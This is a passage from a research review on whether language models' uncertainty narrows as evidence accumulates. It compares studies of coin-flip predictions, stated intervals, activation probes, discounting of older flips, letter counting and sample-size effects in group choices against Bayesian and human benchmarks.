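The main worry is that the stated numbers may have little to do with the uncertainty that governs the model's predictions. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, where the answer is a power of ten. Across several models, intervals that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, they also built intervals from the probabilities that the model gave to different answers:

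| Requested coverage | Stated intervals | Intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The flat middle column is more worrying than the overconfidence, because intervals that are always too narrow by the same factor could still pass a fixed-proportion test. A 99% interval should be much wider than a 90% interval, yet GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the requested level. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its distribution at a time and leaves out the tails. A model that responds this weakly to the requested level may also respond weakly to sample size.

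Confidence ratings show similar gaps. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities on the same questions and finds that stated confidence is 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive answers. The ratings should total no more than 100%, but the totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answer was presented as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when it was presented as the user's. An experimenter should therefore attribute the estimate to the same source in every prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cautions against calling either kind of confidence better, because the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical.

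Models seem to summarise the range of their own answers better when they can see samples of those answers. *SelfReflect* (2025) scores how well a model's summary captures the range of answers it would give, where lower is better. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 92 with a plain answer, 97 when asked to summarise its own distribution of answers, and 86 when it generated ten answers and then summarised them. The other versions of Qwen2.5 followed much the same pattern, except the smallest, which gained nothing from the samples.

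These comparisons mostly involve questions with a fixed answer, and the spread of a model's answers is not the posterior width for a coin's bias. They still give a reason to test whether stated intervals match sample paths before relying on those intervals. A capable model may also recognise the coin problem and calculate the textbook interval, so its answer would be right even if its next-flip predictions did not depend on sample size.

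### Reading the width from internal activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from these activations. If a probe could predict the posterior width, the experimenter would not need to have the model generate text or ask it a direct question.

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama-2-7B generate 100 possible next values for each of several number series. They then trained probes to predict the quantiles of those values from the activations at the last token. The predicted interquartile ranges closely tracked the sampled ones, so the activations contained information about the spread before the model generated any digits.

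However, that spread combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For a coin, this would be the spread of the next flip, which depends only on the next-flip probability. A probe for posterior width needs a different target. The obvious choice, the standard deviation from the Beta formula, is confounded with prompt length, because both depend only on n when the proportion is fixed. A probe could therefore predict the standard deviation perfectly from the last token's position alone. Position is probably easy to read from activations, since processing word order requires it.

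Varying the proportion of heads at a fixed length helps a little, because the ideal standard deviation then varies too. After 40 flips, it is 0.076 with 20 heads and 0.049 with 36. But a probe could still predict it by combining the length with the proportion of heads, without finding anything that represents uncertainty. Piskorz and colleagues also tested their probes on series lengths that were absent from training, but in a fixed-proportion design a probe could pass that test by extrapolating from position.

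A better target for a probe is a width measured from the model's behaviour, such as its response to a contradicting flip, across prompts of equal length. Even a successful probe would show only that the activations contain this information, not that the model uses it when predicting.

### Choosing a measurement

The ideal values below assume a flat prior. Those for sample paths are the standard deviations of estimates from 20-flip paths.

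| Measurement | Ideal values for 3 in 4 and 30 in 40 | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-flip probability | 0.67 and 0.74 | The posterior mean | The width |
| Spread of sample paths | 0.20 and 0.12 | The width, after allowing for sampling noise | A meaningful width if predictions drift as the path grows |
| Correlation of the next two flips | 0.143 and 0.023 | The width, from a few predictions | Whether the correlation comes from an unknown bias or an expected pattern of runs |
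| Fall after one extra tails | 0.095 and 0.017 | How strongly the model resists new evidence | Whether a large fall reflects a wide posterior or extra weight on recent flips |
| Stated 90% interval | 0.34 to 0.92 and 0.62 to 0.84 | The uncertainty the model reports | Whether the same uncertainty governs its predictions |
| Probe on activations | Depends on the target | Whether the activations contain the target information | Whether the model uses it, or whether the probe has only learned prompt length |

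## Do models become more certain as coin flips accumulate?

Longer series of flips generally make language models harder to sway, but usually by less than they should, and in some models the effect fades after a few dozen flips. The four main coin-flip studies provide only limited evidence for this, because two measured only the model's estimate of the bias, not its certainty, and three fixed the coin's true bias, which lets the sample proportion vary from one series to the next. The table gives model sizes as numbers of parameters (weights).

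| Study | Models | What stayed fixed | Flips shown | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, the largest GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | True bias, at 0.5 | 20 to 100 | Width |
| Gupta and colleagues | Open models of up to 12 billion parameters | True bias, at many values | Up to 100 | Estimate |
| Samanta and colleagues | Seven open models, 3 to 70 billion parameters | True bias, at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Up to 100 | Estimate |
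| Li and colleagues | Nine open models, 8 to 397 billion parameters, and three proprietary ones | Sample proportion, at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | 8 to 64 | Resistance to new flips |

### The spread of generated flips, from 20 flips to 100

Falck and colleagues told each model that the tosses were independent, with an unknown probability p of landing 1, and then listed the outcomes as ones and zeros. Replacing the digits with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference. Each model generated 200 sample paths, each half as long as the observed series. The researchers then compared the spread of the paths' estimates with that of an ideal reasoner following the same procedure. They made this comparison only for a fair coin, because that was the only setting where every model's average prediction stayed roughly steady along short paths.

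For an ideal reasoner seeing an even split, the standard deviation of the path estimates falls from 0.19 at 20 flips to 0.09 at 100. The spread narrowed more slowly than this for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the ideal, although GPT-3's departures from it were clearer in single runs than in the median. Narrowing too slowly is a more serious failure than having a spread that is always too wide, because a model could produce the wide spread merely by counting each flip as a fraction of a flip.

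GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on small samples, where its spread was too narrow, while on large samples its spread was too wide. Falck and colleagues argue that an unusual prior can't explain this, because a prior strong enough to make the spread narrow at the start would have kept it narrow later. The Beta formulas support this argument, since after 100 evenly split flips, no Beta prior can make the posterior more than about 1% wider than the flat prior does.

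The test fixes the coin's true bias instead of the sample proportion. This does little harm, because the ideal width hardly changes with the proportion when the split is near even. Even 14 heads in 20 flips would make the posterior only about 7% narrower than an even split would. A bigger problem is that a path of ten flips can only give an estimate that is a multiple of 0.1. The measured spread at 20 observed flips therefore changes in coarse steps, which could make GPT-3.5's overconfidence there hard to measure accurately.

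The good results for Mistral-7B and GPT-3 are also weaker evidence than they look. Paths get longer as the observed series gets longer, so the estimates from them would cluster more tightly even if the model learned nothing. A model that ignored the flips and always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would produce path estimates with a standard deviation of 0.16 at 20 flips and 0.07 at 100. That spread narrows at the right rate and is only 15% to 18% below the ideal, so passing this test is less informative than failing it.

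Generating longer paths did not help. When Falck and colleagues showed the open models 100 flips and had them generate 1,000 more, the generated series drifted steadily towards ones. They also noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two of their six models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), generally did worst. They ran GPT-4 only on the checks for steady predictions, so the evidence on how instruction tuning affects width comes from one comparison, between GPT-3.5 and the largest GPT-3. The two models are similar apart from the tuning, but OpenAI had not published enough about them to rule out other causes.

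Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 on 10,000 simulated coin series brought its predictions closer to consistency, but it still failed some checks.

### Estimates that start from heads

Gupta and colleagues found that every model favoured heads, sometimes strongly. Before seeing any flips, models without instruction tuning typically gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias, such as a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%. Some models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", which suggests that "tails" was rarer in the text used to build their vocabularies.

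Showing models actual flips worked better than stating the coin's bias. The researchers found that three flips considerably reduced the gap between the model's probability of heads and the coin's true bias. More flips reduced it further, but 100 did not close it completely. Model size made little difference. In Pythia, a family of models built to be comparable from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was mostly worse at using the flips than the smaller ones.

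None of this shows growing certainty, because error would also fall for a model that ignored the number of flips. If a coin had a bias of 0.75 and a model simply repeated the share of heads it had seen, its average error would be 0.21 after three flips and 0.03 after 100, because that share gets closer to the true bias. An ideal reasoner with a flat prior would improve from 0.14 to 0.03. Both still have some error after 100 flips, so part of the remaining gap in the experiment comes from chance variation in the flips rather than a fault in the model.

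Samanta and colleagues avoided that last problem by comparing each prediction with the ideal estimate for the same flips. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. After each new flip, they prompted the model with the running totals of heads and tails and asked it to predict the next flip by answering A or B. They read the probabilities of the two letters, then swapped the letters' meanings and averaged the results, so that a preference for "A" would cancel out.

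Predictions for the three biases moved apart as flips accumulated, and more clearly in larger models. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions were frequently much closer to 0 or 1 than the ideal estimate. Miscounting is unlikely to explain these errors because the prompt included the totals.

The overshoot may come from the question itself. The best single guess for a coin that favours heads is heads every time, so a model trained to give the best answer may put nearly all its probability on that letter while estimating the bias correctly. A model might even answer a different question, namely which side the coin favours, and the ideal probability for that does approach 1 as flips accumulate. A single probability can't show whether the overshoot reflects an exaggerated estimate of the bias, a habit of picking the likelier option, or justified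 certainty about a different question.

The way the flips arrived mattered too. In one version, each flip came in its own message and the model's side of the conversation contained only the word "Noted." In another, all the flips came in one prompt. Small models could give visibly different predictions for the same flips, and the difference shrank in larger models. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the average distance from the ideal estimate was:

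| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

An 11-point difference from presentation alone is larger than the 7-point rise in an ideal reasoner's estimate from 3 heads in 4 flips to 30 in 40. A fixed-proportion test should therefore present the flips in the same way at every sample size.

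### "Bayesian" in two senses

Falck and colleagues conclude that their experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models update in a broadly Bayesian way given enough flips, and that most errors come from poor priors. These conclusions concern different properties. Gupta and colleagues test whether a model's point estimates follow the evidence, and they state that they are not claiming models are explicitly Bayesian. Falck and colleagues also require the model's predictions to stay consistent as it generates more flips, and its uncertainty to shrink at the right rate.

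The properties are connected because a sample path is a chain of next-flip predictions. If a model's next-flip probability were exactly right after every possible sequence of flips, its paths would have exactly the right spread. Approximately correct predictions guarantee much less. After 30 heads in 40 flips, one extra tails should lower the probability of heads by 0.017. A model whose predictions were always within 0.02 of the ideal could lower it by more than three times that amount, or even raise it slightly. Its estimates would look excellent on a graph, but its resistance to new evidence could still be far from ideal.

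The estimates in the coin experiments support the phrase "act Bayesian" in a loose sense, but not the stronger reading that the model keeps track of how much evidence it has. The word "falsify" is fair for exact Bayesian inference, but most of the models passed the short-path coin checks, and the clearest failures came with long paths and with data other than coin flips. In one test with normally distributed numbers, the prompt stated that the variance was 1. Uncertainty about the mean should have made the variance of the generated numbers slightly higher than 1, but for GPT-3.5 it was only 0.71.

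Another result complicates the claim that errors come from priors and not from updating. Gupta and colleagues tracked models' predictions flip by flip and found that ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit them well. To fit the predictions, they had to give older flips less weight.

### What discounting would do to certainty

In that experiment, the coin had a bias of 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. The researchers applied their discount factor, gamma, to both parameters of a Beta distribution before adding each new flip:

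```
a ← gamma × a + 1 if the flip is heads, otherwise gamma × a
b ← gamma × b + 1 if the flip is tails, otherwise gamma × b
```

The weights of the flips can't add up to more than 1/(1 − gamma), however long the series is. The prior fades in the same way, so the posterior eventually becomes as wide as it would be if it were based on only that many full-weight flips. In the table below, the discount factors come from the experiment. The other two columns are calculated from them, and the standard deviation assumes an estimate of 0.75.

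| Model | Best-fit gamma | Most flips that can count | Smallest implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 0.12 |

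With Llama-3.1-8B's factor, 4 flips count as 3.3, 40 count as 8.3 and 400 count as 8.4. The model would become more certain between 4 and 40 flips but hardly any more certain between 40 and 400, while an ideal reasoner's standard deviation would fall to about a third between 40 and 400.

The discounting in the top half of the table looks too heavy to be called slight, which is how Gupta and colleagues describe it. With Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's factor, the most recent flip carries 69% of the total weight in a long series. If that flip is tails, the estimated probability of heads can't exceed 0.31, even if every earlier flip was heads. This is closer to repeating the last outcome than to estimating the coin's bias. Among the three model pairs, the instruction-tuned version discounted more heavily than the base version in Gemma and Llama but less heavily in Mistral.

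The researchers fitted these factors to a coin whose bias changed, so the ceilings count strongly against the models only if the same factors hold for a stable coin. Discounting old flips is sensible when the bias changes. After 100 flips, a reasoner who counted every flip equally would put the bias near 0.5, halfway between the old value and the new one, while the coin was landing heads a quarter of the time. A model that discounted old flips only after detecting a change would also get a factor below 1, because the fit assumes one factor for the whole series.

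Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the approach to dice and normally distributed numbers, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with and without instruction tuning. Every fitted discount factor was again below 1. The discounted model described the predictions well, with the mismatch between them typically making up less than 13% of the total error. But after 50 observations, the die's favoured face changed and the mean of the numbers jumped from 2 to −2. The study therefore adds evidence that models adapt to change in an orderly way, but it doesn't show how they behave when the underlying probabilities stay the same.

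A direct test would fit the discount factor to series of flips from a coin with a constant bias. If a model discounts older flips, its estimates rest on a few recent ones and never stop fluctuating. With a true bias of 0.75 and Llama-3.1-8B's factor, the average error would level off at about 0.09, whereas weighting all flips equally would reduce it to 0.03 after 100 flips.

### How many new flips is an old record worth?

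Li and colleagues provide the closest thing to this test, along with results for much newer models. They fix the sample proportion and measure what they call the weight of a belief. The model first gets a record of old flips and then 16 new ones. By varying the proportion of heads in both, the researchers can measure how strongly the model's answer depends on each:

```
Weight = 16 × (effect of the old proportion / effect of the new proportion)
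```

After 64 old flips, the old proportion should affect an ideal reasoner's answer four times as much as the new proportion, so the weight is 64. If a model pulls all its answers towards 0.5, both effects shrink equally and their ratio stays the same. For a Beta reasoner, the weight can also be easily converted to a width by using it in place of n in the usual formula.

The researchers could read usable weights from the next-flip probabilities of three models, all tuned for chat, and the three behave quite differently as the record grows:

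- **Llama-3.1-8B** gives 64 flips a weight of 17, and the weight hardly increases beyond 32 flips. With a flat prior and an estimate of 0.75, a weight of 17 implies a standard deviation of 0.097, when 64 flips justify 0.053.
- **Qwen3-8B** gives the record a weight of 3 to 7 at every length, so eight times as many flips make it little or no more certain.
- **Qwen3.8-27B** gives the record about a third of its length. This resembles counting each flip as a third of one: the model is too uncertain throughout, but its uncertainty falls at the right rate.

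Llama's levelling off looks like discounting, but the fitted discount factors don't predict it. After 16 new flips, the instruction-tuned version's factor of 0.47 would leave an old record with almost no weight, and the untuned version's 0.88 would leave it with a weight of only 2.4. A weight of 17 would require a factor of about 0.96. Llama's rate of forgetting seems to depend on the prompt, as one would hope if it had discounted heavily before because the coin was changing.

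The layout complicates this explanation. Those 16 new flips were on a separate line under their own heading. When Li and colleagues added them to the end of the original line instead, Llama's next-flip probability did not respond to their proportion at all, whereas discounting would have given the newest flips the most influence. On a scale where 1 means the prediction followed the new proportion completely, Qwen3-8B's response was 0.08 and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.18. The researchers describe the new flips as "all but ignored", but that fits Qwen3.8-27B poorly, because an ideal reasoner's response would be 0.20.

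They also asked models for explicit estimates, which let them compare all nine open models. Across two wordings of the question, these models gave a record of 64 flips a weight of 20 to 53. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. Changing only the wording could more than double the weight. Qwen3-32B gave the record a weight of 24 when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and 53 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

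Replacing the record with a one-line summary of the counts made the weights more erratic, even though the model no longer had to count. The weight given to 64 flips now ranged from 9 to 151. Raising the stated number of flips from 8 to 64 should have multiplied the weight by 8. In the three smallest models, it multiplied the weight by between 0.7 and 3.5, depending on the model and the question. In Qwen3.8-27B, it multiplied the weight by 15 under one of the questions. These models evidently use the proportion in a summary more reliably than the total.

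Written reasoning largely solved the problem. When Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an answer from the total. The weight of 64 flips rose to between 58 and 67, whether they came as a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. The models can therefore take sample size into account by writing out the arithmetic, but this doesn't show that their predictions have the right width without written reasoning.

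Of three proprietary models from 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight near 64, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude's reasoning step can't be switched off, and Li and colleagues point out that the replies of all three models don't show whether the correct weight arises in the answer itself or in computation before it.

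## Does a larger sample at the same ratio change a model's choices?

Psychologists asked people to judge coins from samples of different sizes long before anyone put such questions to language models. In an experiment published in 1992 that became the template for later work, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky varied both the proportion of heads and the number of spins, and asked people how likely a hypothesis about the coin's bias was. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), a report on this and related research, attributes the results to a single tendency. People focus on the strength of the evidence, which for a coin is the sample proportion, and pay too little attention to its weight, which is the sample size. This makes them overconfident when a small sample has an extreme proportion and underconfident when a large sample has a moderate one. Someone who trusts a glowing letter of recommendation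 from a writer who barely knows the candidate makes the same mistake.

*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) used the idea that people neglect sample size to reconcile two lines of research that seemed to contradict each other. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his collaborators found that people change their minds too little in response to evidence. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that researchers put too much faith in small studies. Neglecting sample size would produce both errors, because Edwards mostly showed people large samples with moderate proportions, while the small studies had fairly strong effects.

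### Measuring how much sample size counts

Griffin and Tversky measured the neglect with a regression based on the Bayesian answer. For a choice between two coins with mirror-image biases, such as 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds are the product of a constant, the sample size and the surplus of heads as a share of the sample. Taking a second logarithm turns the product into a sum:

```
log-odds     = constant × n × (heads - tails)/n
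ln(log-odds) = ln(constant) + 1 × ln n + 1 × ln((heads - tails)/n)
```

The researcher converts people's stated probabilities into log-odds, takes the logarithm of the log-odds and estimates two coefficients. Both would be 1 for an ideal reasoner, but people's coefficient for sample size was less than 1.

Suppose someone's coefficient is 1 for the proportion but only 0.5 for sample size, and their answers are correct when there are 16 flips. If a coin's bias is either 0.6 or 0.4, the correct probability that it is the 0.6 coin is 0.84 both after 4 heads in 4 flips and after 22 heads in 40. This person would say 0.96 after the 4 flips and 0.74 after the 40.

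The overconfident half of this pattern is less well supported than the underconfident half. In *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a 2019 review of experiments in psychology and economics, Benjamin concludes that people overwhelmingly infer too little from evidence, even when the sample is small. People could still be neglecting sample size. If the imaginary person's answers were correct only after a single flip, the person would say 0.69 and 0.56 in the example above. Both answers are too cautious, but the coefficient for sample size is still 0.5. So a coefficient below 1 would indicate human-like neglect in a language model, whether or not the model was overconfident on small samples.

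A fixed-proportion design makes this coefficient easy to calculate, because the term for the proportion is the same in every prompt. Two answers are enough:

```
coefficient for n = ln(large-sample log-odds / small-sample log-odds)
                    / ln(large n / small n)
```

Suppose a model gives the 0.6 coin a probability of 0.69 after 3 heads in 4 flips, which is correct, but only 0.90 after 30 heads in 40 flips, when the correct probability is 0.9997. Its coefficient is 0.43. A model that gave every flip half its proper weight would have a coefficient of 1, because halving the weights changes only the constant. The coefficient of a model that discounts older flips would fall towards zero as the samples grew.

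The second logarithm exists only when the log-odds are positive, so the analysis has to leave out any answer of 50% or less for the favoured coin. These are the model's worst answers, and leaving them out makes the model look better than it is. Averaging the log-odds over many shuffled orders of the flips before taking the second logarithm would avoid most of this problem.

### Which letter came up more often?

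Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, kept the proportion fixed in a task that needs only counting. They showed seven language models a series of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They inserted "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter except the last. After the last letter, the model either answered directly or reasoned in writing first. Each model saw 200 sequences at each length.

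In the main comparison, the more common letter made up 55% of the sequence at every length. The last column below gives the accuracy of a hypothetical model that uses only the last ten letters and guesses at random when they are evenly split.

| Letters shown | Commoner letter | Other letter | Difference | Accuracy from the last ten letters alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 66% |
| 40 | 22 | 18 | 4 | 64% |
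| 60 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 63% |

This differs from a coin test because the question is about the letters shown, not a hidden bias. A perfect counter would be certain of the answer at every length. An imperfect counter whose errors on each letter are independent should do better on longer sequences, because going from 20 letters to 60 triples the difference between the counts but would make the typical total error only about 1.7 times as large.

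The models' direct answers got worse as the sequences grew. Xue and colleagues scored them by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The score is 0 for a model that is certain and right, and 0.69 for one that gives each letter a probability of one half. Averaged over the seven models, the score for direct answers was above 0.69 at all three lengths and rose with length. A model can score above 0.69 even if it is right more than half the time, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. For example, a model that always gave its choice a probability of 0.9 and was right 60% of the time would score 0.98.

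To find out which letters the answers depended on, the researchers used a regression with one coefficient for each position in the sequence:

```
score difference = b + w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wn × xn
```

The score difference is how strongly the model prefers one target letter to the other, in log-odds. Each x is +1 if the letter in that position is the first target, −1 if it is the second, and 0 for any other letter. The intercept b measures any constant preference for one of the targets. The coefficients, called integration weights, show how much a letter in each position shifts the score difference. Counting gives every letter the same influence, so a model that counts should have equal weights. Ordinary regression would give noisy estimates of up to 60 weights from only 200 sequences, so the researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

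In direct answers, the letters near the end of the sequence had a great deal of influence, the first letter had a little, and most of the others had hardly any. The imaginary model in the table shows why this could make longer sequences harder. The last ten letters are half of a 20-letter sequence but only a sixth of a 60-letter one, so they become a slightly poorer guide to the whole. This effect is small and may not account for the whole decline.

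Written reasoning made the weights nearly equal and improved the scores at every length. The weights also grew, but that is weaker evidence of better counting, because a model that answers more decisively has larger weights whatever it bases its answers on.

The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it predicts the next token. They expected that a model using all the letters equally might also attend to them equally when it answered. In the four models where they could measure it, attention to the original letters stayed concentrated on the first and last ones, even after written reasoning. One possible explanation is that, in the examples they inspected, the model went back through the letters, wrote out counts and sometimes checked them, then drew partly on those counts for its final answer. The models wrote much more reasoning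 for longer sequences, and only slightly less when the margin between the letter counts was wider.

This suggests that reasoning produces a count that the direct answer lacks. But Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the model might instead keep a count as the letters arrive and be unable to use it without reasoning. They propose giving models accurate counts alongside the letters, or corrupting the counts models write, to see whether the answers change. Having a count available is not always enough, since the models Li and colleagues tested used a stated total erratically unless they reasoned in writing first.

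Practice with feedback didn't improve the models' answers either. In a separate experiment, each model played ten 20-letter games in one conversation, without written reasoning, and learned after each game whether its answer was correct. Over the ten games, the models assigned less probability to the correct answer and became more confident in their choices. The final letter also influenced their choices more. Either the feedback or the lengthening conversation could be responsible, because both changed together.

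The heavy reliance on recent letters may depend on how the letters arrive, since Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they added new flips to the end of a single line. Putting the whole letter sequence in one prompt would show whether the messages cause this reliance, and Xue and colleagues say it could give a different pattern. Their models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

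### Two groups with the same ratio

Counting letters has a right answer, but many practical choices don't. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between two groups with nothing to distinguish them except how much information there was about each. They adapted two tasks from psychology:

- **Teammates:** The model reads 39 statements about animals from two groups and chooses which group a new teammate should come from. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad. Both are 69% good.
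- **Companies:** The model reads 36 statements about two companies and chooses one to invest in. One company has 16 positive reports and 8 negative, and the other has 8 positive and 4 negative. Both are 67% positive.

The researchers collected about 100 answers per task from each of nine models and from about 100 people. They shuffled the statements each time. The table shows how often each chose the option with fewer statements.

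| | Smaller group of animals | Company with fewer reports |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% |
| Llama-8B | 17% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 30% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 17% | 23% |
| Average of the models | 15% | 31% |

All nine models clearly preferred the larger group of animals, and most also preferred the company with more reports. People also preferred these options, but only slightly. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average gap between models and people from 31 percentage points to 20 for the animals, and from 9 to 6 for the companies.

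Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusion. Most of the statements are positive and most concern the larger group, so a careless reader might link the two and conclude that the larger group behaves better. The researchers treat 50% as the correct rate because the ratios are equal, and they count any significant preference for the larger group as evidence of the illusion.

### Is 50% the right answer?

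An ideal reasoner with a flat prior who wants the better-behaved teammate should pick the larger group every time, though the difference is tiny. For the animals, the posterior mean is 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger group and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller one. For the companies, the figures are 0.654 and 0.643. The smaller sample gives the lower estimate because the flat prior pulls it closer to 0.5. By that standard, GPT-3.5 did almost perfectly at 4%, while humans did poorly at 46%.

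The right choice depends on the prior. Suppose the reasoner initially expects animals to behave well about 90% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of ten statements. The posterior means are then 0.75 for the larger group and 0.78 for the smaller, so the smaller group is the better choice. Indifference is correct only if the prior mean equals the ratio in the statements. A model that ignored sample size would also be indifferent, so it would score perfectly against the 50% baseline, even though a fixed-proportion design is meant to catch that failure.

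A preference for the larger group could also be about risk. Tversky describes Daniel Ellsberg's finding that people would rather bet on a box with a known mixture of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Someone might choose the better-known group for the same reason, without expecting it to behave any better. Tversky concludes that it is very hard, if not impossible, to infer people's beliefs from the bets they choose. The teammate prompt makes this harder because it asks for a choice based on a general impression and says there is no right or wrong answer.

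### What the controls add

Mai and colleagues ran three variations with four of the models. In one, both options had the same number of statements and the same ratio of good to bad. In another, the option with more statements had a slightly lower ratio, with 16 good and 8 bad against 9 and 4 for the animals, and 14 and 8 against 8 and 4 for the companies. In the third, the ratios differed but the number of statements was equal or nearly equal, with 7 good and 6 bad against 9 and 4, or 7 and 6 against 8 and 4.

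Each cell gives the result for the animals, then for the companies. The first three columns of results show how often the model chose the option that originally had fewer statements, and the last column shows how often it chose the option with the lower ratio.

| Model | Original | Same volume, same ratio | Larger option has a lower ratio | Similar volume, different ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
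| GPT-4o | 5%, 21% | 37%, 43% | 22%, 35% | 30%, 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12%, 43% | 41%, 43% | 31%, 41% | 29%, 36% |
| Llama-8B | 17%, 48% | 52%, 64% | 28%, 57% | 20%, 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32%, 30% | 48%, 46% | 35%, 40% | 39%, 32% |

The equal-volume results make a better baseline than 50%, because they include any preference for particular statements or for the name of a group. Against this baseline, the extra statements about the larger group of animals made the models choose the smaller group less often, by 16 to 35 percentage points. Llama chose the smaller company 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the same company when the volumes were equal, so the extra reports seem to have moved it towards the larger one. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time in both versions, which suggests that volume had no effect on its choice. With 100 answers in each version, the standard error of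 such a difference is about 7 points, so a difference of 16 points is not far outside chance.

The test in which the larger option has a lower ratio seems to count against the rational explanation. Under a flat prior, the smaller option now has the higher posterior mean, at 0.667 against 0.654 for the groups of animals and 0.643 against 0.625 for the companies. Yet the models chose the smaller option less than half the time in seven of the eight results. Mai and colleagues conclude that more information can often override a better ratio.

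But this rules out only the flat prior. Under a somewhat stronger prior, centred on 50% and weighted as ten imaginary statements, the larger option has the higher posterior mean in both tasks, at 0.618 versus 0.609 for the animals and 0.594 versus 0.591 for the companies. A prior of that weight is not extreme for someone who knows nothing about either group.

The comparison of different ratios at similar numbers of statements is harder to explain this way. All four models preferred the better-behaved group of animals, but they chose the worse-behaved one 20% to 39% of the time. In the original test they chose the smaller group 5% to 32% of the time, and each model chose it less often than it chose the worse-behaved group here. So doubling the number of statements at the same ratio influenced the models at least as much as improving the ratio from 54% to 69%.

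For a Bayesian with a flat prior, the posterior means differ by 0.133 when the ratios differ, but by only 0.012 when the volumes do. A model whose choices become more consistent as the gap between its estimates widens should therefore be much more consistent about the ratio. A prior centred on 50% could reverse this prediction only if it had the weight of more than 104 imaginary statements, four times as many as the prompt contains about the larger group. The differences for Llama and Qwen are small enough to be due to chance, but those for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are larger.

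A simpler explanation is that the models respond to the total number of good acts. The larger group has nine more good acts than the smaller one in the original test, and seven more when its ratio is slightly lower. When the groups have the same number of acts but different ratios, the better group has only two more good acts. Mai and colleagues also classified the models' explanations for their choices, and found that the models often treated more positive statements as a sign of a better group. In the company task, 45% of Llama's explanations added up positive points this way. These explanations fit the pattern of choices, though they may not describe what produced it.

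Responding to totals can be rational if the question is which group is more likely to behave well more than half the time. The number of statements would then matter a great deal, just as the number of flips matters when deciding whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4. For choosing a teammate, the expected behaviour is more relevant.

### Telling an illusion from a reasonable preference

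New versions of the task could separate these explanations. The table below compares three of the explanations: a Bayesian estimate, a tendency to add up the good acts, and an illusory link between the more common kind of act and the group that appears most often. The Bayesian predictions assume a flat prior unless the prompt provides another.

| Change to the teammate task | Bayesian estimate | Adding up good acts | Illusory link |
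|---|---|---|---|
| Most acts are bad: 8 good and 18 bad, against 4 and 9 | Chooses the smaller group | Chooses the larger group | Chooses the smaller group |
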